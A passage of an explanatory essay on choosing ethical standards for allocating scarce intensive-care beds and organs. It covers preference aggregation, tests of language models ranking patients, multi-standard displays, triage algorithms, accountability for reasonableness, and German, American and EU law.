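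People's answers then have to be combined into a single ranking. Suppose that, when weighing survival gain against youth, 55% of those surveyed give survival gain a weight of 0.3 and 45% give it 0.9. In the example with two beds and five patients, the first group would give the beds to A and C, who are 30 and 45. The second would give them to B and D, who are 72 and 60 but more likely to be saved by intensive care.

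| How the researchers combine the answers | Who gets the beds |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | A and C |
| Average the weights, giving 0.57 | A and B |
| Draw lots in proportion to support | A and C 55% of the time, B and D 45% |

Averaging selects a pair that neither group would choose. Majority rule gives the second group no influence, however often the same disagreement arises. Drawing lots gives both groups some influence, but chance then partly determines which patients live. Zilberstein and colleagues took the average in their study of heart transplants. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* mentions several competing methods but does not identify the best one.

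Deciding what counts as an error is harder still. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct only mistakes that people would recognise as mistakes by their own standards. This works well when someone forgot a fact or misread a number, but when the missing information is about drinking, the result depends on which facts the researchers supply. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2025) mention two that could influence people's judgments in opposite ways. Factors beyond a person's control contribute to heavy drinking, and a return to drinking is the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant. Researchers could present both facts, but they would still have to decide how prominent to make each and when to stop adding more.

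In another case from the same article, it is unclear whether people made an error. The researchers described a patient who was twice as likely as average to reject a new liver. One group of participants was told that the cause was the patient's immune system, and 91.9% found it acceptable to give the patient lower priority. The other group was told that the patient would probably not take the necessary medication, and only 69.8% found it acceptable. The risk of rejection was the same in both versions, and the researchers found no morally relevant difference between them.

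If the researchers are right, the gap of 22 percentage points is a mistake that a corrected model should remove. But some participants may have thought it unfair to penalise people for something they had not yet done, and might still think so after careful thought. The researchers consider this objection and conclude that saving more lives could outweigh it. That is a moral argument, so a program that "corrected" the participants' answers would be applying the researchers' moral view.

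### Asking a language model

A language model can choose between patients without a new survey. Dickerson and colleagues compared such choices with people's, using cases and human answers from three earlier studies. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. All date from 2024 or 2025, and the companies have since released more capable models, which may choose differently.

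The first test had 14 pairs of patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers gave each model the full set 60 times. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Their choices about dependants differed from people's and from one another's. The table shows four models' answers to two of the questions.

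| Model | Chose a 32-year-old with two dependants over one with one dependant | Chose an 18-year-old with no dependants over a 32-year-old with two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 3% |

None of the patients in these two questions drank. A hospital using GPT-4o would have given the second kidney to the 18-year-old, and one using Gemini 2.0 Flash would nearly always have given it to the 32-year-old.

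The second test compared eight kinds of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy apart from their kidneys or in remission from skin cancer. The models and 289 people agreed on which two kinds should come first and which two last. For the other four, people usually gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models gave more weight to drinking. Some models also followed one feature rigidly. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and was in remission from cancer.

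A third set of cases separated easy choices from hard ones. When one patient was better on every feature, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the features conflicted and people were divided, most models often disagreed with the majority. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

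If a model's answers match people's in easy cases, that is weak evidence that it shares their standard, because almost any standard gives the same answers there. A committee would learn more by testing the model on cases its members disagree about.

### Certainty and coin tosses

Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the more common choice. For eight of the models, only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers went against the model's more common choice. This compares many people with one model answering repeatedly, and a single person asked 60 times might also be fairly consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model over and over, so its answers should reflect how people's judgments vary.

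Consistency is not necessarily a fault in an allocation tool. The SOFA protocol also gives the same priority to the same score every time, and patients could reasonably complain if it did not. But a committee that sees 60 identical answers could wrongly conclude that the question is easy, even though one person in six would have chosen the other patient.

The models still usually picked a patient when the researchers reworded the coin-toss option as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku was undecided most often, though much less often than people.

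Some models' choices depended on details that should not matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in 5 of the 14 pairs when the researchers described the second patient first, while GPT-4o changed in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. In the test with eight kinds of patient, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked light drinking above youth when they could see their earlier answers and reversed that order when they could not. Someone who asked each question in a new conversation would have found a different standard from someone who asked them all in the same conversation.

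Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, who ran the liver surveys, had a similar experience with ChatGPT in 2023. They suggested that it could allocate livers either by using a list of weighted values or by summarising past decisions. When they tried this, its responses were inconsistent and at times contradictory.

### The standard inside an answer

When a model names a patient, it in effect ranks some features above others, even if nobody asked it for a principle. Its training on human writing and its developers' later adjustments shape which patient it names. If it chooses A over B in the example with two beds, it has given more weight to A being 42 years younger, or to something associated with that, than to B's survival gain being 40 percentage points larger.

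We cannot tell from a few answers which standard produced them. Suppose a model ranks the five patients A, B, C, D, E. Ranking by life-years gained gives this order, and so does the earlier score that combines survival gain and youth, with equal weight on each. Now add F, a 35-year-old whose chance of survival would rise by 40 percentage points with a bed, but who has five years left because of another illness. F comes first under the combined score and fifth out of six by life-years gained. A committee that had checked only the first five patients would not know whether the model would give F a bed.

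The committee could ask the model to explain its choices, and the explanations might be useful. But a model can explain one choice well and then make another that does not fit the explanation. To find out whether a stated principle describes the model's choices, the committee would have to use the principle to predict many further answers and check them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose the same work for people, but with a model, each new version may also need a new test.

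A safer approach is to ask the model for a written rule, debate that rule, and apply it with ordinary software. The model's hidden preferences would then no longer decide individual cases.

### Training a language model on human choices

Developers can also adjust, or fine-tune, a model to imitate people. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models using a data set in which 132 people had each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients. They trained the models on each person's first 30 judgments and tested them on the last 10.

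| | Correct predictions when people had to choose a patient | Correct predictions when people could also toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B before fine-tuning | 58.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B after fine-tuning | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Decision tree fitted to the same choices | 77.6% | 64.4% |

All four models improved with fine-tuning, and Qwen 3 14B was the most accurate afterward. The remaining errors may come from disagreement among people rather than poor learning. When people disagree about a pair, a program that does not know who is answering cannot be right about everyone. In the earlier test with 14 pairs, even a program that always predicted the most common human choice would have been right only 82.7% of the time.

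Fine-tuning also taught the models to toss coins, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. A committee that wanted a lottery for near-ties could not rely on such a model to identify them. The committee would do better to decide how small a difference counts as a tie and write that into the rule.

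The decision tree did about as well as the best fine-tuned language model. If the tree is short enough to print on a page, committee members can see which questions it includes about age, drinking and dependants, and remove any they are not prepared to defend.

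## Showing results under several standards

A committee that cannot agree on a standard could ask for a tool that applies several. A multi-standard output shows how patients rank under each standard, and people then choose among the standards. The simplest version puts the rankings side by side, as shown below for the five patients in the running example. Under each standard, the two beds would go to the patients ranked 1 and 2.

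| | Survival with a bed | Survival gain | Life-years gained | Sickest first | Youngest first | First come | Rules that give a bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 30 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, aged 72 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C, aged 45 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D, aged 60 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E, aged 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected survivors | 2.17 | 2.32 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 1.65 | |

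A tool that ranked patients only by survival gain would put C fourth, and staff might never learn that C comes first under two other rules.

The bottom row shows how many lives would be lost under each choice. A committee that leans towards youngest first can see that an average of 0.55 fewer people per group would survive than if it ranked patients by survival gain. In their paper on utilitarianism, Savulescu and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison even to people who reject the theory. Once a society knows which policy would do the most good, it can see how much good it is giving up for its other values.

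### Flags, sliders and trade-off curves

Staff who must act quickly may not want to read six columns. The software could instead show one ranking and add a flag when other standards disagree with it. This would work well for the earlier pair of patients, whom all six rules put in the same order. For the five patients here, the six rules disagree about every pair, so a flag for any disagreement would always be on.

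The committee could make the flag more useful by shortening the list of standards. If it rejected the sickest-first and order-of-arrival standards, patient E would get no bed under any of the remaining four, and the software could report that result without a flag. The software would still flag the choice among the other four patients.

With adjustable weights, a user can move a slider between two principles and watch the ranking change. In the earlier score that combined survival gain with youth, the choice of patients changed only at weights of about 0.46 and 0.81. If the display marks these two points, committee members can see that 0.6 and 0.7 select the same patients and don't need to argue over which to use.

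A trade-off curve shows the results of many policies, so people can compare their drawbacks. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe a dashboard that worked this way for the American lung score. Users set targets for outcomes such as deaths, distance travelled and transplant rates for different ages and blood types, instead of setting the weights themselves. Within seconds, the program returned weights that met the targets, or came as close as possible if no policy could meet them all.

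In one illustration, the user asked for the fewest deaths, a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles, and a transplant rate for children under 12 no lower than under the existing rules. The program found a policy that met both limits and reduced simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

The team also plotted deaths on the waiting list against travel distance. Raising the weight on placement efficiency to about 10% shortened journeys with few additional deaths. Raising it further shortened journeys more but increased deaths considerably, and the lung committee chose 10%.

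A bend shows only where the extra travel needed to prevent another death starts to rise steeply. It is a natural place to stop, but a committee could still reasonably choose a lower weight if it thought saving a few more lives was worth much longer journeys.

### A fixed core with optional branches

In *An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues (2020) propose applying one standard to everyone and then choosing among others. Their algorithm is a sequence of steps that doctors could follow on paper.

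1. Ask whether the patient wants the treatment, and respect a refusal.
2. If the need is not urgent, try a less intensive treatment first.
3. If there is enough for everyone, treat equal needs equally, which in intensive care often means first come, first served.
4. If there is not enough, give priority to patients with a high chance of survival and a short expected stay.
5. If this does not decide who gets treatment, use one or more optional principles.

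The fourth step is compulsory. It combines the two forecasts in a single number:

adjusted chance = chance of survival ÷ (expected length of stay ÷ average length of stay)

If the average stay is five days, a patient who needs ten and has a 50% chance of survival has an adjusted chance of 25%. Doctors use this adjusted chance to sort patients into three groups. Those with a high chance, perhaps above 80%, get the treatment, and those with a very low chance, perhaps below 10%, usually get ward or palliative care. The cut-offs change with the number of beds available.

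The optional principles apply when a group has more patients than remaining beds. A society might hold a lottery, or require a minimum life expectancy, such as five years, and perhaps a minimum quality of life. It might favour health workers or the young. It might also offer treatment for a fixed trial period, after which doctors would withdraw it. Savulescu and colleagues regard all of these as potentially defensible. They say utilitarians would favour considering length and quality of life, while egalitarians would favour the lottery.

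The original formula uses the chance of survival with treatment, but in his 2025 article Savulescu describes the compulsory step as ranking patients by the increase in their chance of survival. This difference changes who gets a bed in the example. If all five patients would stay equally long, the original formula gives the beds to C and B, and the optional principles are never used.

Suppose the committee uses survival gain instead, and counts gains above 50 percentage points as high and those below 10 as low. B is the only patient in the high group and gets the first bed. E is in the low group, so A, C and D compete for the second bed. A lottery would give each a one-in-three chance, while priority for the young would give the bed to A. A minimum life expectancy of five years would not decide between them, since all three would live longer than that.

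Savulescu suggests that programmers could build such algorithms into AI. People would write the procedure, and the AI would gather the facts and apply it. Anyone who disagreed with a step could find it and propose a change.

### Is the compulsory step common ground?

Savulescu and his co-authors made this step compulsory because they thought it had the widest support. Public surveys and several moral theories favour saving more people. Savulescu calls it the least controversial choice, but notes that Taurek and Harris would reject it in favour of equal chances, and that pure utilitarians would instead rank patients by quality-adjusted life years.

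The argument for the step begins with a coastguard who can reach either a raft with five people or a raft with one. Nearly everyone would save the five. Savulescu and colleagues then say that saving the greatest number "logically entails" choosing patients with a higher chance of survival. This follows if the only aim is to save as many people as possible. But the coastguard chooses between a larger and a smaller group, whereas a hospital with one bed will treat one patient whatever it decides. If the hospital always chooses the patient with the better chance, people with a serious chronic illness may never get the bed. They might agree that the coastguard should save the five and still ask for a lottery that gives them some chance of treatment.

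Length of treatment, the other half of the step, has less support. Savulescu and colleagues compared six guidelines from Italy, Britain and the United States. All six used the chance of survival, but none used the length of treatment.

Doctors who provide ECMO seem to be divided in a similar way. For *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Dao, Savulescu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 48 ECMO staff, mostly intensive care doctors, from an international research network. Most agreed that the top priority was doing the most good overall, and a majority rejected the view that it was giving patients equal chances. During the pandemic, 88% said their units always or often considered the chance of survival, but only 54% said the same about the expected length of treatment. The sample was too small and specialised to represent doctors in general.

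Counting length of treatment can change the ranking substantially. Suppose B would need 30 days and the others ten, which is the average stay. Dividing B's survival gain of 60 percentage points by three gives 20, the same as A's, and D moves into first place with 30. But this adjustment makes sense only if other patients will keep arriving to use the time saved. If the surge is ending, the bed would stay empty and B would lose priority without anyone else benefiting. The right adjustment therefore depends on a forecast of demand as well as on forecasts about the patients.

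Using expected length of treatment to set priority can also put disabled people at a disadvantage. The Dutch triage simulation included an otherwise healthy 40-year-old man with Down syndrome and COVID-19. According to *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, two of the four teams that assessed him lowered his priority because they expected him to need longer to come off the ventilator. The other two discussed this but did not count it against him.

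So the compulsory step is a contested standard, though its first half is probably less contested than any of the optional principles. A committee that adopts this step should defend it openly, because people who object to it cannot opt out, as they can with the later steps.

### A vote among standards

The software could also count each rule as one vote and give the beds to the patients whom most rules select. With the six rules in the table, B and C would get the beds. The result depends heavily on which rules are on the list, so this method is less neutral than it looks.

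| Rules that count | Who gets the beds |
|---|---|
| All six | B and C |
| All except youngest first and first come | B and D |
| All except highest survival with a bed | a five-way tie |

A committee could have a good reason to make the last change and drop the rule based on survival with a bed, because survival gain is a better measure of how many lives a bed saves. Each of the five patients then gets a bed under exactly two of the remaining rules.

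Adding a rule can matter as much as removing one. If the designer adds quality-adjusted life-years, and all five patients have the same quality of life, the new rule selects A and B, as the life-years rule does. A then ties with C for the second bed because the list now, in effect, counts years of life twice.

The method of counting matters too. If the software adds up each patient's ranks under the original six rules, A and C have the lowest totals, 15 and 16. B, who tied for the most votes under the first method, comes third with 18 because two rules put B last.

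There is also little reason to give standards equal votes, because standards don't have interests and opinions as people do. A committee could weight each standard by its members' confidence in it or by public support for it, but it would then be setting weights again. It is safer to use the vote to summarize the results than to make the decision. If removing a single rule changes the winners, the committee knows that it has to argue about that rule.

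The same problem affects every output that shows several standards, even one without a vote. Someone decides which standards appear, which one comes first, and which forecasts they rely on. A display that leaves out lotteries, for example, may lead staff to overlook them. The committee can reduce this risk by publishing the list with its reasons and by inviting people who may lose out to propose additions. Listing every possible standard would not solve the problem, because there are endless ways to combine the principles and most readers would give up.

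### Choosing for each group of patients

A hospital that lets staff choose a standard whenever patients compete for a bed can treat identical patients differently. Suppose two identical groups of five patients arrive in the same week. On Monday, one team ranks the first group by survival gain and gives D a bed. On Tuesday, another team puts the youngest first and refuses a bed to a patient exactly like D. Supporters might say that choosing a standard each time respects the details of each case, but those details don't explain why these two patients were treated differently.

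Switching between standards can also give worse results than a consistent compromise. If half the teams rank by survival gain and half by age, the beds go to B and D half the time and to A and C the other half. On average, 2.05 patients in each group survive and the beds add about 12 life-years. If every team chose A and B, those averages would rise to 2.22 survivors and 15 life-years, and the patients treated would be slightly younger. A committee that cares about survival, life-years and treating younger patients would therefore do better to agree on one policy than to let each team follow its own.

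A choice of standards also makes favouritism easier. Each of the five patients gets a bed under at least two of the six rules, so a doctor who knows one of the patients can always find a rule that supports that patient. Even when the standard is fixed, doctors sometimes adjust the facts to get the outcome they want. Dutch guidelines let teams prefer the patient with the better chance of survival only if the difference is more than 20%. After the simulation, intensive care doctors described how a team that wanted to avoid a lottery could turn an estimated difference of 10% into 20%.

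Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, found something similar among 41 clinicians and ethicists in Washington State. The teams only had to sort patients into five categories by chance of survival, but some members moved patients up or down because of pregnancy or the expected length of treatment.

An open choice of standard is arguably more honest than a distorted forecast. If staff have to record which standard they used and why, an auditor can look for patterns, such as a unit that puts the youngest first only when a colleague's child is involved. This helps, but the auditor would find the pattern only after several patients had lost their beds. Requiring staff to choose the standard before they see the patients would prevent more of the harm.

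Bedside staff might also be blamed for a choice that the hospital had avoided. The participants in Washington agreed that a separate triage process could protect bedside doctors, but many still felt personally responsible for the outcome. One was relieved that others had already worked out the framework, and could not imagine having to decide from scratch who should get what. An emergency doctor disagreed, saying that struggling with each decision honoured the patient in a way that following an algorithm could not. This is a stronger reason to let doctors deliberate about patients than to make them choose a theory of fairness during a night shift.

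### Choosing once, in advance

The lung committee used its dashboard before anyone's place on the new list depended on the result. Its members saw deaths, distances and transplant rates for whole groups, and could not tell which future patients would gain. They then fixed the weights, and every hospital applied the same score. Choosing the weights in advance avoids most of the problems of choosing them for each group of patients, and leaves time for public comment.

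Staff may not follow a standard even if it was chosen in advance. The Dutch guidelines resemble the algorithm by Savulescu and colleagues, except that the country had already chosen the branches. The guidelines apply medical criteria first, then prioritize certain health workers who caught COVID-19 at work, then younger age groups, and finally use a lottery. The law requires hospitals to follow these steps once the government declares a national shortage.

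Even so, four teams in the simulation disagreed sharply about a 22-year-old woman who needed intensive care after a suicide attempt. Two gave her the first bed, one put her last among the patients it would admit, and one refused her a bed for a reason that was not in the guidelines. The other four teams all gave first place to a 17-year-old in a similar condition.

Some of this inconsistency comes from disagreement with the rules. *Rationing in the intensive care unit in case of full bed occupancy* surveyed doctors about an earlier Dutch guideline for full units and found that their answers to test scenarios followed it 50% of the time. Doctors who rejected its basic approach, or did not know it, were less likely to follow it. In *Physicians' Acceptance of Triage Guidelines in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, half of the senior doctors interviewed knew their local guidelines but said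 they would adapt them to their own expertise and preferences. A multi-standard display might help if doctors used it while the rules were still being decided, because they could see why the committee had rejected the alternative they preferred.

Structured rules seem to make judgments more consistent. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, nine senior doctors assessed 40 cases, both by intuition and with a computerised algorithm for sorting intensive care requests. They agreed with one another more often when they used the algorithm. Their agreement then scored 0.61, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They still disagreed considerably, presumably because they had to judge what to enter.

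No committee can foresee every case. The Dutch teams complained that their guidelines did not mention pregnancy or severe depression, and some thought it unjust that a 39-year-old would come before a 40-year-old. A hospital could let staff flag a case that the rules did not anticipate, and the committee could rule on it for all similar patients in future. A doctor at the bedside would then see one ranking and perhaps a warning, while the committee kept the full display for its reviews.

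### What experiments have tested

Few researchers have tested whether showing several standards changes decisions, and there is even less evidence that it improves them. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, reviewed 75 papers on algorithms for allocating scarce services, most of them in healthcare. Only about a third discussed ethical issues in choosing the algorithm's goal.

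The lung dashboard is the best example from practice. The committee chose weights that the analysis had highlighted, so the display probably influenced its choice. But nobody can say how much of the new policy was due to the display, because no second committee worked without it for comparison, and several of the people who reported the dashboard's success had built it.

The evidence on overload is indirect. In the Dutch simulation, teams took an average of 56 minutes to rank eight patients under one set of guidelines. An intensive care doctor in Washington warned that more information "can lead to decision paralysis". Software could produce six rankings instantly, but staff would still need time to discuss them.

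In *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* (2021), Ramos, Ranzani and colleagues tested how pressure affects Brazilian intensive care doctors. They told one group to answer quickly and added distracting videos, sounds and a three-minute alarm. Both groups disagreed with an expert panel in about 20% of cases. However, 41% of the distracted doctors did not finish the questionnaire, compared with 17% of the others, so the doctors who coped worst may be missing from the results.

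The way the researchers presented a choice had a larger effect. In one version of a case, doctors had to decide whether to give the last bed to an urgent patient or reserve it for someone having planned surgery. In another, the surgical patient already had the reservation, and doctors had to decide whether to cancel it for one of two urgent patients. The odds of wrongly favouring the surgical patient were about five times higher in the first version, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 20. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to a bias that arises when people face multiple choices. But the second version included more patients, so the result is better evidence that wording matters than that extra options confuse doctors.

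Forecasts can also influence which standard people adopt. In an online experiment, members of the public decided which of two homeless households should get a place in supported housing. Almost two-thirds of those who had earlier seen forecasts of how households would fare favoured the household with the better outlook. Only about a third of the other participants did, and most of them favoured the household in greater need. A hospital display that emphasises survival forecasts might likewise lead staff to give more weight to prognosis and less to urgency, even if it lists both.

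Asking several language models would not reliably produce several standards. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics, and all chose justice most often. They usually treated justice as equal distribution and less often as giving more to those in greater need. A panel of 11 models could therefore look diverse and still leave out a major standard. Language models also rarely show hesitation over such choices, whereas Dickerson and colleagues note that disagreement and hesitation are widespread among people, even in controlled experiments. A committee that wants to hear the case for several standards would do better to assign each model a different standard.

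A trial could directly test the effect of showing rankings under several standards. Researchers in Vienna used a suitable format for *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, in which 32 doctors assessed 59 ward patients for intensive care with help from two AI systems, one with explanations and one without. A new trial could randomly assign triage teams to see either a single ranking, under a standard they had chosen beforehand, or several rankings side by side. All teams would assess the same invented patients, with a time limit for some patients.

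The researchers could also test for favouritism. One of the invented Dutch patients was an intensive care doctor from the team's own hospital. The researchers could tell only half the teams that he was a colleague, then see whether those teams more often chose a standard that gave him a bed. They could also remove one standard from some of the displays to find out how much the list of standards influences decisions.

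Such a trial could measure how long teams took, whether different teams treated the same patient alike, and whether members could say afterwards how many fewer patients were expected to survive because of their choice. It could not score teams on whether they chose the right patient, because that would require choosing a standard. The trial would also have to be fairly large. Ramos and colleagues calculated that they needed 104 doctors to detect a fall in appropriate decisions from 80% to 54%, and a trial comparing teams of three or four people would need several times as many.

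## Assigning the choice and answering for it

If a standard is best chosen once and in advance, someone still has to choose it. That could be a bedside doctor, a hospital triage committee, a professional body, a national organ agency or a legislature, and each is likely to make different mistakes.

### Five possible choosers

The bedside doctor knows the patient and can act at once, but also owes that patient loyalty, which makes it hard to be fair to people in other hospitals. In American heart allocation, doctors can request an exception that moves a child up the waiting list. Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2026) examined whether these exceptions went to the children most likely to die in *Status Exceptions and Misalignment of Medical Urgency in U.S. Pediatric Heart Transplantation*. They found that children with exceptions were less sick than those who met the ordinary criteria, and that a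 national review board dating from 2021 did not correct this. This can happen without any doctor being dishonest, because once other doctors request exceptions, a doctor who doesn't puts their own patient at a disadvantage.

A hospital triage committee has no patient of its own to protect, and it can debate a rule and write it down. However, two hospitals in the same city may choose different rules, so a patient's chance of a bed could depend on where the ambulance went.

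Professional bodies know what doctors can forecast, and they can revisit a standard as medicine changes. In *Ethical Considerations for Heart Organ Allocation*, a statement for the American Heart Association, Khazanie, Drazner and colleagues (2026) suggest that the tradition of giving hearts to the sickest patients first may need periodic reassessment. Cardiologists are well placed to predict what would happen under another rule, but they have no special authority on whether urgency should count for more than years of life. Hospitals may also ignore their guidelines.

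A national agency can apply one rule everywhere and check the results in its own records. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Cardiothoracic Advisory Group* describes the group that advises Britain's transplant service on hearts. Each transplant centre sends a physician and a surgeon, who vote alongside the chair, a centre manager and two lay members. Clinicians therefore have most of the votes, including on moral questions.

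Such questions can look technical. Under the 2018 policy set out by Zalewska in *Heart Transplantation*, the service balanced good outcomes against priority for the sickest, provided a patient had more than a 50% chance of surviving the year. By 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant had raised this threshold to 75%. A very sick patient with a 60% chance would have met the 2018 threshold but not the 2022 one. Better surgery might justify a higher threshold, but it could not determine how much higher it should be.

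National rules can also be crude or out of date. American children waiting for a heart fall into three broad categories, and Stanford Medicine (2024) reports that less sick children were sometimes offered hearts before sicker ones. In Britain, *Review of the Super-Urgent Heart Allocation Scheme* (Lim, 2025) describes concern that a growing number of adults in the top tier was affecting everyone below it.

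Only a legislature can bind every hospital and answer to voters for doing so. It can forbid hospitals to ration intensive care on grounds such as disability, even when doctors or the public would accept them. But legislators often avoid the subject, and a majority may neglect small groups.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to divide the work. A legislature would say which grounds nobody may use to choose between patients. A national or regional body would choose the standard in public, since patients at different hospitals compete for the same care. Doctors would supply the facts and report cases the standard doesn't cover.

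### Accountability for reasonableness

Because reasonable people disagree about who should get scarce care, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin describe a fair way of deciding, which they call accountability for reasonableness. Heinrichs (2023) lists its four conditions in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*

1. Publicity: anyone can find out what the decision was and the reasons for it.
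2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all justify to each other, would accept as relevant.
3. Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation ensures that the first three conditions are met.

British transplantation partly meets the third condition. Doctors can ask a panel to give a heart patient urgent status outside the usual criteria, and the panel votes, normally within 24 hours (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). A similar panel for livers approved appeals for 118 adults, of whom 95 received a transplant, and 98% of those recipients were alive a year later (Hakeem and Gupta, 2026). The usual criteria would apparently have excluded many people who did very well.

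Both panels consider individual patients. Someone who thinks the standard itself is unfair needs a separate way to challenge it, and a committee that offers only appeals about individual patients has met half of the condition.

The relevance condition is harder to meet. The philosopher Alex Friedman, whose criticism Heinrichs summarises, points out that whether age is relevant depends on whether one counts lives, years or the chance of a full life, and reasonable people defend each of these. People who agreed on what is relevant could still disagree about how much weight to give each factor. With the earlier score that combined survival gain and youth, committee members could agree that both matter and still choose any of three pairs of patients. People also disagree about who counts as reasonable. Someone who believes that all life is sacred may think it unreasonable even to propose leaving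 that belief out of the decision.

Another critic, Gabriele Badano, objects that the condition permits cost-effectiveness analysis, which adds up benefits across people instead of considering what each person has at stake. Badano would allow only principles that nobody could reject if everyone were looking for principles that others could accept. This protects individuals better, but each of the five patients loses under several of the rules and so has some reason to object to them. A committee would first have to decide which objections are strong enough to count, which would reopen much the same dispute.

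A fair procedure gives people a reason to accept a decision as legitimate even when it goes against them, but it does not show that the decision was right.

### Does predictive AI require a change?

Heinrichs thinks the four conditions are incomplete. Under the relevance condition, a committee looks at the reasons behind a rule. But a rule can disadvantage a group even if nobody uses group membership as a reason, because other information can stand in for membership.

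He gives the example of American kidney allocation. An early policy gave priority to patients whose tissue matched the donor's, in order to gain the most quality-adjusted life-years from each kidney. Most donors were White, and tissue types differ between populations, so fewer patients of colour received kidneys. A later policy gave less weight to matching, which reduced the gap but also somewhat reduced the life-years gained. Neither policy used ethnicity, and fair-minded people could have accepted the reasons for the first one without knowing its effect on patients of colour.

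In a second example, an algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their future healthcare costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among people with the same past costs, patients of colour were considerably sicker. When the researchers used health instead of cost, many more patients of colour qualified. Heinrichs points out that analysing the algorithm also let researchers measure past inequality. He concludes that decision-makers should have to measure how a proposed rule would affect different groups before they adopt it, and that AI tools can help.

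Daniels and Sabin's third condition, that a committee must revise its rule when new evidence appears, partly covers the duty to measure first. The duty still adds something, because the evidence appears only if someone looks for it, and until then patients go without treatment. The age effect in the British liver score, for instance, came to light years after the score took effect.

However, AI matters less to this argument than Heinrichs suggests. His kidney example comes from an older textbook of medical ethics, and he accepts that the weakness existed before the debate about algorithms drew attention to it. Measuring group effects often takes only counting. The strongest reason to involve AI is that a complex model can use stand-ins that nobody on the committee would think to check.

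Measurement also requires someone to choose the groups and the measure of fairness, and common measures conflict when survival rates differ between groups. Heinrichs accepts that measurements cannot show which principles are just, and that a measure may badly serve people who were left out of designing it.

### What the law already fixes

In 2020, nine disabled people asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to make parliament act, because they feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care beds ran out. In an order of 16 December 2021, the court held that parliament's failure to protect them violated the constitution's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability. It accepted that doctors could rank patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, but was concerned that they might assume, without checking, that a disabled patient's chance was poor. The professional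 guideline did not remove this danger, because it was not binding and treated frailty and severe additional illness as signs of a poor chance of survival.

Parliament responded with a law that took effect on 14 December 2022. Hospitals could rank patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival, and could not consider age or how long someone would live afterwards. Two experienced specialists had to agree on each decision. The law also banned withdrawing treatment, as Knochel and colleagues described.

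Intensive care and emergency doctors challenged the law. On 23 September 2025, in an order published that November, the court declared the triage rules void because they restricted doctors' professional freedom and the federal parliament had no power to make them. Parliament's power to fight infectious disease did not extend to distributing treatment. The ban on withdrawal is therefore no longer federal law, though the court did not find it unjust. The 2021 ruling on disability still stands, but triage rules are now up to Germany's 16 states, which could choose different ones.

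American anti-discrimination law limits the standards hospitals can use. Under regulations the Department of Health and Human Services issued in May 2024, hospitals that receive federal health funding may not refuse treatment because they think a disabled person's life is worth less. When deciding who gets care, they also may not use a measure that values extra years of life less because of disability. A hospital therefore could not use quality-adjusted life-years to refuse B a bed because B uses a wheelchair, though it could still rank B by an individual forecast of survival.

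Separate regulations from the same month cover computer and paper tools that support decisions about patients. Hospitals may not use these tools to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds. From 1 May 2025, hospitals also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use such characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Heinrichs's argument shows a gap in this second duty. SOFA's kidney measurement can put Black patients at a disadvantage, but a search for tools that use race as an input would miss SOFA because it does not use race. The general ban could still apply to it. A later administration can rewrite these regulations, so a committee should check the current text.

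The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Developers must manage the risks of these systems, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee and override them. The Act does not prohibit automated triage or specify which patients should come first. It does not name organ allocation, but it does cover software for that purpose if the software counts as a medical device. The duties for triage systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

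These laws mostly rule out certain reasons for giving or refusing care. A committee could obey all of the American and European rules and still have to choose between allocating by survival gain and holding a lottery.

### A human who always agrees

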